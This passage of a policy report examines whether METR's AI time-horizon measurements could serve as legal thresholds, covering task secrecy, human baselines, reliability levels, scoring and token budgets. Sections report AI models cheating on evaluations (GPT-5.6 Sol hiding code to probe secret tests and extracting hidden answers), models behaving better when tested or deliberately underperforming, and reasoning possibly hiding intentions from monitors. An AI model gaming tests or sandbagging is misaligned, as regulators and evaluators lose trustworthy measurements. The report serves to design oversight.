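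A participant in a discussion under *The “Length” of “Horizons”* quoted METR's defence that it rated the tasks because it expected these factors to make real work harder for AI agents, and that it ran three further experiments on how well the results carry over to the real world. Another participant welcomed the experiments but doubted that they answered the objection. Witkin's 30% figure also covers only the models in METR's original paper, so it can't show how later ones would do on messy tasks. A regulator could still use the ratings to reserve a share of each length band for messy tasks, so that the suite doesn't become tidier as the tasks get longer.

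Witkin's stronger complaint is that it is unscientific to generalise to all software engineers from so few testers, who largely share one network. The engineers who set most of the human times came mainly through the professional networks of METR's employees, and typically had more than three years' experience or a degree from one of the world's top 100 universities. METR used 286 successful attempts on 97 tasks, about three per task.

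He also objects that testers earned $50 to $100 an hour and so made more money by working slowly, which would have lengthened the human times and inflated the AI systems' horizons. Bonuses offset some of this incentive. On a task that took people eight hours on average, an engineer paid $75 an hour would have earned $150 more by taking two extra hours. But the engineer would also have received $300 for succeeding and another $600 for finishing faster than everyone else, so working slowly was profitable only for someone unlikely to finish first.

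*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis published after METR's November update, found an error in the other direction. METR leaves failed human attempts out of its times, so a task that half the testers failed can look as quick as one that everyone finished. Counting the failures raised horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time barely changed in any version of the analysis. Witkin's objection therefore does little to weaken METR's claim that horizons are growing quickly, but a law with a 12-hour limit depends on the level of the horizon, which is much less certain.

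If stronger engineers tended to get the harder tasks, their times would make those tasks look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler could not test for this further bias because METR had not released the necessary data. Whoever runs an official suite could prevent it by assigning tasks to testers at random. They could also recruit from a professional register instead of a network of friends and colleagues, and pay a fixed fee with a bonus for speed.

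### Why longer tasks cost so much more

Suppose a regulator wants *k* successful baselines for a task that takes a person *t* hours, pays testers *w* an hour, and finds that a share *s* of attempts succeed. If failed attempts take as long as successful ones, the task costs about

$$\text{cost} = \frac{k \times w \times t}{s}$$

The cost would grow in proportion to task length if *s* stayed the same, but *s* probably falls because a longer task gives people more chances to get stuck or give up. The table assumes three successful baselines per task at $100 an hour. The success rates are guesses, though METR's testers failed about half of their attempts at its longer tasks.

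| Human time | Share of attempts that succeed | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 80% | $375 |
| 8 hours | 50% | $4,800 |
| 40 hours | 40% | $30,000 |
| 160 hours | 25% | $192,000 |

The longest task here takes 160 times as long as the shortest but costs 512 times as much. Paying testers for thirty such tasks would cost nearly $5.8 million. The successful attempts alone would take 14,400 hours, almost six times as long as all the baselines in METR's 2025 paper combined.

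Even a government with that money would have trouble collecting enough human baselines. Each attempt takes a specialist about a month, and nobody can give a fair baseline on the same task twice. Coherent month-long jobs that need no contact with customers or colleagues are also rare. METR has mostly used expert estimates instead of measured times, though by its own analysis such estimates are often wrong by a factor of two or more. Its January 2026 suite had measured times for five long tasks, one fewer than the smaller suite it replaced.

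*Tracking difficulty with feature portfolios* proposes recording several attributes of each task instead of relying on human time. It particularly recommends the combined cost of the people and AI needed to complete the task, because this seems easier to measure. That measure may suit forecasters, but it would make a poor legal unit. The combined cost falls whenever AI gets cheaper or better, so the same task would have a different value each year, and the meaning of a dollar limit would change without legislators voting to change it.

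### METR's suite of November 2026

How long a suite lasts before it saturates depends on how fast the best systems improve. If the longest horizon it can measure is *L*, the best current horizon is *H*, and horizons double every *D* months, the time left is roughly

$$T = D \times \log_2\left(\frac{L}{H}\right)$$

METR's January suite could measure horizons up to about 16 hours. Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes, so with a doubling time of four months, the suite should have lasted a little over six months from that release. It lasted about half as long, because Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in February. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for that winter called the suite "nearly saturated". Models partly saturated MirrorCode, a set of long coding tasks that METR built with Epoch AI, while it was still in development.

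By this formula, a legislature that wanted a suite to last three years at the same pace would need it to measure horizons 512 times as long as today's best. If today's best were 40 hours, the suite would need tasks that take a person about ten working years.

METR's update of 20 November 2026 added much longer tasks. In it, Kinniment and colleagues tested publicly available models for abilities relevant to speeding up AI research, and described these abilities in their title as "getting harder to measure". Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that systems such as GPT-6 Astra now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks AI can complete still doubles every few months.

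Most of the human completion times in the new suite are estimates, so a system's measured horizon of 40 hours depends largely on experts' opinions of how long the work would take. If those opinions were consistently a third too high, the true figure would be 30 hours. An error of that size is tolerable on a chart that spans seconds to weeks, but a ban at 35 hours would wrongly cover this system.

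The results on the new judgement tasks are harder to interpret. Models did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff found none of the AI-designed tests useful, yet they rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing them, compared with "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier.

These findings seem to conflict, but the bar may mark a competent attempt rather than a design METR would choose to run. Faisal's statement that none of the designs was good enough for METR to use fits this reading, but neither account explains the grading scale. According to both, the newer models had improved a great deal, but METR had not gained a usable test from them.

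Scores on judgement tasks are difficult for a regulator to use because experts must read every answer. Those experts may disagree, and the developer may know some of them. The suite also has too few judgement tasks to predict how fast models will improve on them, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on this kind of work to remain hard to establish. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed the tests but said a fuller understanding would take much more work.

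Leaving out judgement would skew the official number, though. Newsroom America explains that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success, has driven gains in coding and maths because a program can check the answers. A suite that a program can score therefore consists of the kind of work at which AI is improving fastest. The sensible course is to base the legal limit on the checkable tasks and publish the judgement results beside it, so that officials can see whether a model with a long horizon can also direct research.

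### Keeping the tasks secret

METR keeps most of its tasks private because anyone who knows them can train a model on them. It counts 34 of the 228 as public: one of the 66 very short tasks, 28 of the 157 from HCAST, and all five from RE-Bench. The public listings include a request that developers not train on the tasks, but nobody enforces it.

Witkin had estimated much higher exposure for the older suite. He traced 35 of its 46 HCAST families and found that 21 of them (60%) consisted of public tasks, 11 with public solutions and 10 without. He concluded that models might have memorised many of the answers. In March 2026 METR recalculated the horizons for its newer suite without the public tasks. Most changed by only 5% to 10%, and some went up, which is good evidence against widespread memorisation, at least on the tasks that METR counts as public.

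Opus 4.6 was the exception. Its horizon fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. The difference came almost entirely from a few tasks that its predecessor, Opus 4.5, had often failed:

| Public task | Opus 4.5 passed | Opus 4.6 passed |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on a small chat model (RE-Bench) | 0% | 100% |
| Running a model on coding-contest problems in Rust (RE-Bench) | 25% | 100% |
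| Working out a scaling law from small experiments (RE-Bench) | 25% | 86% |
| Repairing a model's embedding (RE-Bench) | 50% | 100% |
| Finding a formula that fits data (HCAST) | 0% | 83% |

Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR's explanation does not involve such training either. The RE-Bench tasks reward patient optimisation, at which Opus 4.6 is unusually good in general, and so few tasks are this long that a handful can change the result substantially. The scores may all be genuine, but under an eight-hour limit, the decision to include 34 public tasks would still have determined whether Opus 4.6 was legal.

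Using only private tasks would remove every RE-Bench problem, and these are among the tasks most relevant to automated AI research. A government would do better to write private replacements than to drop the subject from the test.

Tasks can leak even if nobody publishes them. Every paid tester sees some of them, and if a model runs on its developer's servers, the evaluator has to send the full text of each task there. To keep the developer from collecting the tasks, the regulator could run the model on computers it controls, or forbid the developer to keep the text and audit compliance. A company could also train for the test without having the tasks. *How to game the METR plot* notes that it could collect exercises on the same topics, such as machine learning and cybersecurity.

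A leaked suite mainly helps a company trying to stay under a legal limit by showing it which tasks the model needs to fail. One check is to add a few newly written tasks to every official test. If a system does far better or far worse on the old tasks than on new ones of the same kind and length, the regulator has a reason to investigate. It shouldn't treat the gap as proof of misconduct, because Opus 4.6 had a large gap between public and private tasks with no sign of misconduct.

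### The Volkswagen problem

Regulators have dealt before with products that behave differently when tested. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of fitting diesel cars with software that detected an official emissions test from clues such as the steering wheel's position and how long the engine had been running. The software ran the pollution controls in full during a test but cut them back on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen said about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

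Official laboratory tests failed to detect Volkswagen's emissions cheating for years. The first strong evidence came from researchers at West Virginia University, who drove cars on ordinary roads with portable emissions equipment. Keeping the laboratory driving cycle secret would probably not have caught Volkswagen any sooner, because the software only had to detect that a test was under way.

METR wrote in its progress report that AI systems, too, are typically aware when someone is testing them, and that they behave better then. It also warned that capable models may hold back on tests of ability. Volkswagen's engineers wrote the car software on purpose, whereas a model might learn during training to hold back without anyone at the company intending it. A law should therefore punish companies that train models to fail, and separately let the regulator set aside a result it has reason to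 distrust, without having to prove that anyone cheated.

METR has improved the automated monitors it uses to look for cheating and deliberate underperformance. In a related experiment, it gave agents a second task alongside one from HCAST and had another model read their actions to spot the extra work. The monitor's success rate depended on its strength relative to the agent. A regulator testing the most capable system in the world might therefore have no equally strong monitor, except one from the same developer or a direct competitor.

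Europe responded to the emissions scandal by adding road tests, which began in 2017 and at first allowed cars to emit about twice the laboratory limit. For AI, the equivalent of a road test is a record of how the system performs at ordinary work. Agents usually do much worse there than on benchmarks, as Naam's comparison showed. A system that did better at its developer's own work than on the official suite would therefore stand out, even if the two sets of tasks didn't match closely. But the developer holds the records, so the regulator would need the power to inspect them without notice.

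### Replacing tasks without changing the law

A task becomes less useful once its answer leaks or every leading system passes it. The regulator can't delete all the easy tasks, however, because estimating the horizon from the success curve requires both passes and failures. It could retire a fixed share of tasks every few months and keep the rest for comparison between versions. Publishing the retired tasks, along with their scorers and human completion times, would let outsiders look for mistakes without exposing the tasks still in use.

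A new version changes what the legal limit means. Suppose a law had set a limit of four hours on METR's 2025 suite, and the regulator wanted one equally strict on the 2026 suite. The models that METR measured on both give different answers:

| Model | Change from 2025 to 2026 suite | Limit equivalent to the old 4 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | +7% | 4 h 17 min |
| Claude Opus 4 | +18% | 4 h 43 min |
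| o3 | +29% | 5 h 10 min |
| GPT-5 | +55% | 6 h 12 min |

No single conversion factor works for all of them. The regulator could take a middle value, but it should admit that this is a policy choice and consult the public on it. Nguyen and Fithian's advice to read horizons together with diagnostic plots is useful here, since the plots show whether longer tasks in the new version are still harder for AI. If they aren't, no conversion will make the limit usable.

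Comparing versions of the suite also requires running old systems on the new version. METR re-estimated time horizons for only 14 of the 33 models it had measured on its first suite. Some of the others were no longer publicly available, a few would have needed substantial changes to their scaffold, and others were too far behind the frontier to be worth the effort. A statute could require developers to keep a working copy of every officially tested system. It should also specify the suite version used for each decision, so that a system cleared on one version doesn't become illegal when the next is released.

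### Who should own the suite

Developers can't be trusted to own the test that decides whether their products are lawful. METR has the most experience measuring time horizons, but it chooses which models to measure and says on its time-horizon page that limited capacity may delay its results or lead it to skip some releases. That is reasonable for a charity, but a legal test has to assess every system the rule covers by a deadline, including those from companies that refuse to cooperate.

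Commercial laboratories could provide the testing capacity, but they might be lenient with developers that hire them. European carmakers traditionally chose and paid the firms that tested their new models, which gave those firms a reason not to be strict. Since 2020 the European Commission has been able to test cars already on sale and fine their makers. An AI law could charge the developer a fee and let the regulator assign the laboratory.

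A public body such as the UK's AI Security Institute is the most natural owner. It can keep secrets under legal penalty, demand access to models, and answer to a court. It would still need METR and others to write tasks, and it should keep task writers apart from the people who run the tests, since someone who has spent months building a task will be tempted to defend it. It would also have to stop staff who know the current tasks from moving straight to an AI company. Few people are qualified for this work, as METR's own pool of testers shows, and a suite of month-long tasks would draw on the same few hundred specialists whom the companies most want to hire.

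## What counts as success

Even a well-guarded test suite produces only a set of passed and failed runs. The statute must still specify how often a system has to succeed at a given task length, and who decides whether a run succeeded. Either choice can change a system's horizon tenfold without any new tests.

### Reading the curve at 50%, 80% or 99%

METR's headline figures use a reliability level of 50%, at which an agent fails as often as it succeeds. At 80% it fails once in five attempts, and at 99% once in a hundred. For an agent that reaches 50% at 12 hours, the formula for other reliability levels gives these horizons, depending on the slope β of its success curve:

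| Reliability level | Horizon if β = 1 | Horizon if β = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 108 hours | 467 hours |
| 50% | 12 hours | 12 hours |
| 80% | 3 hours | 71 minutes |
| 95% | 38 minutes | 5 minutes |
| 99% | 7 minutes | 20 seconds |

The columns match at 50% and differ about twentyfold at 99%. Anson Ho (2025), in *Where's my ten minute AGI?*, did the same calculation for the best models of spring 2025. Their horizon of about an hour fell to 15 minutes at 80% and to less than a minute at 99%.

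A higher reliability level makes some laws stricter and others looser. A ban on systems with horizons above eight hours would cover this agent at 50% but not at 80%, whichever slope is right. A law that let agents work unsupervised on any task shorter than their horizon would allow this agent 12-hour jobs at 50%, but only jobs of a few minutes or seconds at 99%. Legislators therefore have to decide whether they are worried about what a system can do or about the mistakes it will make.

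A 99% limit would suit a law about mistakes, but METR doesn't report a 99% horizon. METR explains that this would take many more tasks, and very short ones, which are harder to design and to time people on. To be 95% confident that an agent fails less than 1% of the time at a given length, testers would need to see it pass about 300 different tasks of that length without a failure, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. METR's January 2026 suite has 228 tasks across all lengths.

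Broken tasks also matter far more at this level. If a scorer wrongly rejects correct answers on one task in a hundred, a perfect agent scores 99%, and a very good one scores below that. METR removed or changed 40% of the tasks in its first suite, so an error rate of one in a hundred would be very hard to achieve.

METR expects time horizons at high reliability to grow much like the 50% and 80% horizons have. That may hold over several years, but it is a weak basis for a law because the 50% and 80% horizons can diverge for months at a time, as they did in rough curves based on OpenAI's internal figures.

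In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects to the 50% figure altogether. Responding to alarm that Claude Mythos Preview had nearly exhausted METR's tasks, he argues that it had done so only at an arbitrary 50% success rate, that the same tasks left plenty of room at 80% and more at 95%, and that a chart requiring only 50% success does not address reliable performance.

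He is right for anyone who wants to hand work to an AI system without checking it afterward. As one reader commented under the essay, a 50% success rate is very useful when a person checks everything before it ships, but a disaster when the output goes straight to a customer. Reliability matters much less to people who intend harm. A criminal group that got into half of the networks it attacked would be one of the most dangerous in the world, and a legislator who dismissed that success rate as too unreliable to matter would have misunderstood the purpose of the law.

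Marcus's remark about spare room has a practical use, though. When Mythos Preview's 50% horizon had reached the suite's 16-hour measurement limit, its 80% horizon was about four hours. With a four-month doubling time, a legal threshold based on the 80% horizon would have stayed measurable for about eight months longer.

Legislators might also ask how reliable people are. Ho points out that METR's human testers succeeded on nearly all four-second tasks but only about half of one-hour tasks. Many of those failures had causes that don't apply to AI, such as boredom, interruptions, or a pay scheme that rewarded giving up early. Still, a law that required 99% success on hour-long tasks would set a standard that METR's paid professionals did not meet, and someone would have to measure "the reliability of a skilled person" before a law could require it.

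The phrase "80% success" is ambiguous. It can mean that the agent succeeds at 80% of its attempts across all tasks of a given length, or that it has an 80% chance on a task of typical difficulty for that length. Some tasks are much harder for AI than their human time suggests, and averaging over them flattens the curve of success rate against task length, so that it reaches 80% only at much shorter lengths. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) reports an estimate by the statistician Jonas Moss that the two readings put the 80% horizon about ten times apart. METR's curve is the average over all tasks. If a statute gave only a percentage, a company could argue for the typical-difficulty reading instead.

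### Rare successes on long tasks

At the other end of the table, the agent with a 12-hour horizon would succeed one time in ten on tasks of 108 or 467 hours. Whether that should matter legally depends on the consequences of a failure. If the attempts are independent, the earlier calculation for an attacker with five targets applies here, and the chance of at least one success in 22 attempts is 1 − 0.9²², or about 90%. Someone who can make 22 attempts and tell which one worked then has something close to a reliable system for work of that length.

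An agent looking for a security flaw in a downloaded copy of a program can try many times, because nobody notices the failures and running an exploit shows whether it works. A mathematical proof is similar if software can check it. Other tasks give the agent one chance. An intruder inside a company's network may set off an alarm with the first clumsy command, after which the company blocks later attempts too, so retrying can't raise a 10% chance of success.

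The cost of recognising success matters as much as the cost of failing. If an attempt costs *a*, checking it costs *v* and its chance of success is *p*, each success costs on average

$$\frac{a + v}{p}$$

Suppose, with invented prices, that an attempt costs $50 and succeeds one time in ten, on a task that takes a person 40 hours at $100 an hour. If a program checks the results at no cost, each success costs $500, an eighth of the $4,000 the person would charge. If an expert who also charges $100 an hour needs half an hour to check each attempt, each success costs $1,000. If the expert needs five hours per attempt, each success costs $5,500, and hiring the person is cheaper.

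All of this assumes that attempts are independent, and METR's results suggest that they mostly aren't. Near its horizon, the GPT-5 agent had mixed results on only about a third of the tasks, and the rest were evenly split between certain passes and certain failures. If it succeeds half the time on the mixed tasks, its overall success rate on a single attempt is 50%. After four attempts, its chance of having solved a task at least once is

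$$\frac{1}{3} + \frac{1}{3}\left(1 - 0.5^4\right) \approx 65\%$$

If each attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, four attempts would have given a 94% chance of at least one success. Here the total cannot exceed two-thirds, however many attempts the agent makes, because it never solves the remaining tasks.

Zhao cites a broader figure from Nguyen and Fithian's analysis of METR's data. In 83% of cases, an agent's runs at one task all ended the same way, against about 60% if the runs had been independent. The 22-attempt calculation therefore gives an upper limit on the chance of success at a single task. An average success rate of 10% could mean that the agent has a 10% chance at every task, or that it always solves one task in ten and never solves the others. In the second case, 22 attempts at a task it can't solve would all fail. This matters more to a researcher who needs one particular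 problem solved than to an attacker, who can switch targets.

A regulator doesn't have to guess which of these is closer, because METR already runs every task six times. For dangers where a model can fail and try again with little consequence, the regulator could count a task as solved if any run passes. GPT-5 would then have solved about two-thirds of the tasks near its horizon instead of half. For a rule about unsupervised work, the regulator could require every run to pass. In a preprint, Merlet Echavarría fitted a curve for repeated success to METR's data and found that requiring four successes out of four made the 50% horizon 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter on average. Both measures depend on the number of attempts, so the test conditions would have to fix that number too.

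### Half-lives and their revision

Estimating rare successes, or very reliable ones, means extending the curve beyond the lengths at which METR has good data, and there its shape matters a great deal. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, proposed the simplest shape in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*. He supposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, counted in the minutes a human would take. Success then declines like the number of atoms in a radioactive sample:

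$$p = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{t/h}$$

The 50% horizon *h* is the agent's half-life. An agent with a half-life of 12 hours succeeds at a quarter of 24-hour tasks and an eighth of 36-hour ones. If it has not failed in the first ten hours of a task, it still has an even chance of lasting another 12. Ord expected this because a task is often a chain of steps, any of which can end the attempt. The half-life formula fitted the 2025 data well with a single number for each agent.

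Hamilton (2026) tried a more flexible curve from medical statistics, the Weibull distribution, which lets the rate of failure change as a task goes on:

$$p = e^{-(t/\lambda)^{\kappa}}$$

Here λ sets the scale and κ the shape. If κ is 1, the curve is Ord's, with a constant failure rate. If κ is above 1, failure becomes more likely as the task goes on, and if it is below 1, failure becomes less likely. Hamilton found values below 1 for every model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best ones, and about 0.37 for humans. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord accepted this and gave up his constant rate. He concluded that his earlier formula had been too pessimistic about tasks longer than the 50% horizon and too optimistic about shorter ones.

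The table compares three agents that all have a 50% horizon of 12 hours but follow different curves. The Weibull column uses a κ of 0.6, and the last column uses METR's formula with a slope of 0.6.

| Human time of the task | Constant rate | Weibull | METR's curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 94% | 86% | 82% |
| 4 hours | 79% | 70% | 66% |
| 12 hours | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 40 hours | 10% | 24% | 33% |
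| 167 hours | 0.006% | 3% | 17% |
| Independent attempts for a 90% chance at 167 hours | about 36,000 | 66 | 13 |

METR's data don't extend far enough to determine whether a month-long task would take 13 attempts or 36,000, which is the difference between a present danger and none. Hamilton found that the Weibull curve and METR's formula fit the data about equally well, with each fitting better for seven of 14 models. They gave nearly the same horizons at success rates between 20% and 80%, but at 99%, Ord notes, the Weibull horizon was a twentieth as long as METR's formula implied. Hamilton estimates that telling the curves apart at failure rates around 0.01% would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks.

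A legislature can set the success rate between 20% and 80%, where the choice of curve hardly matters. To regulate rare successes on long tasks, it should have agents attempt long tasks and count the successes rather than rely on a formula fitted mostly to shorter ones.

Zhao shows that a time-horizon curve can't support the claim that AI agents get safer the longer they work, a stronger claim that these curves have also encouraged. If it were true, inspectors could concentrate on the start of a long job. Suppose half of all tasks give an agent a half-life of one hour and the other half give it a half-life of 16 hours. The failure rate on each task is constant, but the average success rate is 73% on one-hour tasks, 36% on eight-hour tasks and 25% on 16-hour tasks. Average success drops by 27% over the first hour, but by only about 4% an hour between 8 and 16 hours. The failure rate appears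 to fall only because the longer tasks on which the agent still succeeds are almost all of the easier kind.

Repeated runs contain more information. If the rate of failure is constant within each task, four runs of a task all succeed as often as one run succeeds on a task four times as long. Merlet Echavarría's ratio of 2.3 to 2.4 is well below four, which suggests that failure becomes more likely as a task goes on, the opposite of what Hamilton's curves suggest. It could also mean that difficulty for AI rises faster than human time. Under assumptions that the data can't verify, Zhao finds the same pattern in all five of the most capable models in METR's 2025 data. In the 2026 data, it holds for three of the five leading models with suitable runs, and for none of ten models when Zhao uses only tasks with measured human times. Zhao's paper is a preprint, and Zhao discloses that AI assistants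 did much of the derivation, but the point about mixtures has long been known in the study of human mortality and doesn't depend on the new results.

Zhao argues that only an experiment on the same task at several lengths could settle the matter. Mittal (2026) ran one on nine models in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* In one task, the agent had to follow a chain of links, each of which it could find only by inspecting the one before. GPT-4o-mini succeeded every time with two or four links, 20% of the time with eight, and 7% with sixteen. On the study's other tasks, accuracy at each step fell from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last third, and agents rarely recovered from an error. The tasks were artificial puzzles and the models were old or small, so the figures don't carry over to current systems, but they do give legislators a reason not to relax supervision in the later hours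 of a job.

*Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* offers another way to read the data, without a failure rate. It treats task length as a difficulty rating, like a chess player's Elo rating. An attempt is a match between an agent and a task, and a task takes longer because it is a stronger opponent. In the simplest version, an agent of strength *h* beats a task of strength *t* with probability *h*/(*h* + *t*), which is METR's formula with a slope of 1. On this reading, a week-long task is one hard match rather than 40 hourly chances to make a mistake, so an agent that fails at it may lack some skill that more careful work wouldn't supply.

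### Automatic scorers and human judges

This report has so far assumed that someone can tell whether a run succeeded. METR found that agents performed substantially worse when people judged the whole result than when a program did the scoring. The Claude 3.7 Sonnet solutions that passed their tests but were not fit to merge are one example. Tests check whether code does what it should, but a project's maintainers also have to read, extend and trust it.

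A stricter judge can shorten a horizon a great deal. Suppose reviewers accept a share *a* of the runs that pass automatically, and that this share is the same at every task length. The agent then reaches 50% by the reviewers' standard only where the automatic curve stands at 0.5/*a*. For the agent with a 12-hour horizon and a slope of 0.6:

| Share of automatic passes that reviewers accept | 50% horizon by the reviewers' standard |
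|---|---|
| 100% | 12 hours |
| 80% | 5 hours 7 minutes |
| 60% | 49 minutes |
| 50% or less | None |

In the last row, the agent succeeds less than half the time at every task length, so it has no 50% horizon. A ban at eight hours would cover this agent if a program scored its work, but not if reviewers rejected one in five of its passing results.

How success should be judged depends on the danger. Someone breaking into a server needs code that works once, not tidy or well-documented code, and a program can check whether it works. For hacking, human review of quality would shorten the measured horizon for reasons unrelated to the harm. In AI research, later work builds on earlier work, and an experiment with a hidden flaw can waste months. A threshold for automated research should therefore take account of human judgement, even though this would produce a shorter measured horizon and a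 more lenient law.

Human judges are slow and expensive, they disagree, and they may be harder on work that they know came from a machine. AI judges are cheaper, but they may be fooled by work that only looks finished. OpenAI used an AI judge for its internal figures. TechRadar reports that agents in those figures succeeded at 69% of communication tasks and 43% of tasks that involved building research infrastructure. Some of that gap is probably real, but some may exist because a flawed message can pass for a good one more easily than flawed software that has to run.

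A regulator could keep automatic scoring as the legal test and have experts review a random sample of the passes without knowing whether a person or an AI did the work. The sample would show how much the automatic horizon overstates useful work, but it would be too imprecise to set the horizon. If reviewers accepted 80 of 100 sampled passes, the true share could plausibly be from 72% to 88%, which puts the agent's stricter horizon between about 3 and 7½ hours.

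### A model that cheated

Another weakness of automatic scoring is that an agent can pass without doing the task. In June 2026, METR reported that it had caught GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model it tested before release, cheating more often than any public model it had tested with the same basic scaffold (METR 2026). METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using strategies the task forbids, to improve the result. On one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. On another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

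METR's normal practice is to count such runs as failures. It also worked out what would happen if it left them out or counted them as successes:

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval | Under a 24-hour limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Allowed |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Banned |
| Successes | Over 270 hours | Not given | Banned |

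The lowest figure is about the same as Claude Opus 4.6's, and the highest is nearly seven working weeks, as Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* points out. METR doesn't regard any of the three as a robust measurement. Based on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend, it judged that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models.

Each way of counting cheating assumes something about what the agent would have done without the loophole. Suppose it tries a long task ten times, passing honestly twice, failing honestly four times and cheating four times. Counting the cheating as failure gives a success rate of 20%. This assumes the agent couldn't have passed those four runs honestly, though it may have cheated only because that was easier. Leaving the four runs out gives 33%, which assumes it would have done as well on them as on the others. This method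 also discards the most data where the agent cheated most, and for Sol it left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. Counting the four runs as successes gives 60%, which credits the agent with skills it didn't use.

METR's rule makes sense for research because it stops a model from setting a record by cheating. Under a legal limit, however, a system that cheats more would get a shorter official horizon and lighter legal treatment, even though a system that hacks its own test is less suited to unsupervised work than one that fails without cheating. A developer could even benefit from leaving the cheating uncorrected.

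A law should require that the loophole be closed and the task run again before any of the three figures is accepted. METR believes that the scaffold's prompts and the wording of the tasks also affect how often models cheat, so clearer instructions might help. If models still cheat often, the regulator could publish the horizon under all three treatments and regard the system as over the limit unless all three horizons fall below it. That would be hard on a developer whose model cheats for harmless reasons, but the developer is best placed to train the model not to cheat.

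This depends on catching the cheating. METR uses language models, keywords and manual searches to find suspicious runs, and several people review the results, so even its automatic score involves a good deal of human judgement. Access to the model's reasoning helps. In 2025, METR reported that AI review of GPT-5's reasoning had uncovered many cases of cheating, and OpenAI also supplied the raw reasoning for Sol. METR thinks it is important that OpenAI doesn't train its models to make that reasoning look good, because they might learn to hide their intentions. It also warns that a future model that seems better behaved may only have learned to avoid detection.

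A regulator would therefore need a legal right to the unedited reasoning, and probably a rule against training on it. METR had neither when it tested Sol. OpenAI gave METR access voluntarily, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report before publication. METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result, but that the public shouldn't rely on the arrangement as formal oversight.

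## Fixing the budget, the clock, the attempts and the agent software

Even a regulator that can tell an honest pass from a cheat must decide how many tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) a model may use, how long it may run, how many attempts it gets and what software it runs in before it can measure the model's horizon. In Lyptus Research's hacking study, GPT-5.3 Codex had a 50% horizon of 3.1 hours with two million tokens per task and 10.5 hours with ten million, according to The Decoder. Under an eight-hour limit, this model would be legal with the smaller budget and illegal with the larger one.

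### Tokens

AISI keeps to its cap of 2.5 million tokens per hacking task and to a simple scaffold so that it can compare models over time, and accepts that this understates what they can do. METR tries to give each model enough tokens that more wouldn't help, and checks afterward whether it succeeded. In METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 had 8 million tokens per task and GPT-5 had 16 million. With one scaffold, Opus 4.5 still seemed to be improving near its token limit, so METR repeated the test with 32 million tokens and found that the horizon barely changed.

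On hacking tasks, extra tokens help recent models much more than older ones. For *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, AISI raised the limit to 50 million tokens, while its partner Irregular, a security company, allowed 1,000 turns. Recent models made good use of 10 to 50 times the usual budget. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 to 50 million tokens. AISI also tested seven models on its simulated network attacks. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports that raising the budget from 10 to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, with no plateau, and that the person running the model needed no particular technical skill.

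On the narrow tasks, AISI found that each doubling of the budget adds about the same number of percentage points to the success rate:

$$p = p_0 + b \log_2\left(\frac{B}{B_0}\right)$$

Here *p*₀ is the success rate at a budget of *B*₀ tokens, and *b* is the gain from each doubling of the budget. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. That is 4.6 doublings, so *b* is about 5.4 percentage points. If that gain per doubling held, reaching 50% would take another 3.7 doublings, or a budget of about 650 million tokens. A regulator who tested this model only at 2 million tokens would greatly underestimate what it can do.

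AISI warns that its samples are too small to give precise success rates, and that the pattern may not hold for all software tasks. METR's result with Opus 4.5 suggests that the pattern doesn't hold for all of them. An official test should therefore set separate budgets for hacking and software tasks, and report results at several budgets so that readers can see whether the model was still improving as the budget grew.

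### Cheaper computing, same model

A legislature might prefer to fix the budget in dollars, because developers' tokens differ in price and in how much work they do. But if computing gets cheaper, the same money buys more tokens. The two Lyptus results give a rough idea of the effect. A power curve through them is

$$H = 3.1 \times \left(\frac{B}{2}\right)^{0.76}$$

where *H* is the horizon in hours and *B* is the budget in millions of tokens. Suppose the official budget pays for two million tokens today.

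| Price of a token | Tokens the budget buys | 50% hacking horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Today's price | 2 million | 3.1 hours (measured) |
| Half | 4 million | 5.2 hours |
| A quarter | 8 million | 8.9 hours |
| A fifth | 10 million | 10.5 hours (measured) |

The model would cross an eight-hour limit by the time prices had fallen to a quarter of their original level, even though its developer had changed nothing. Two measurements of one model can't establish the exact curve, but the time horizon clearly rises as prices fall.

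A budget fixed in tokens has the opposite fault. Once prices fell, the official horizon would stay at 3.1 hours while anyone with the original sum could get a horizon of 10.5 hours from the model, so the law would become looser without a vote. Dollars are the better basis for a law about danger, because attackers pay in dollars. The regulator should recalculate the token budget on dates announced in advance, so that a fall in prices doesn't suddenly make a product illegal.

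### METR's expenditure horizon

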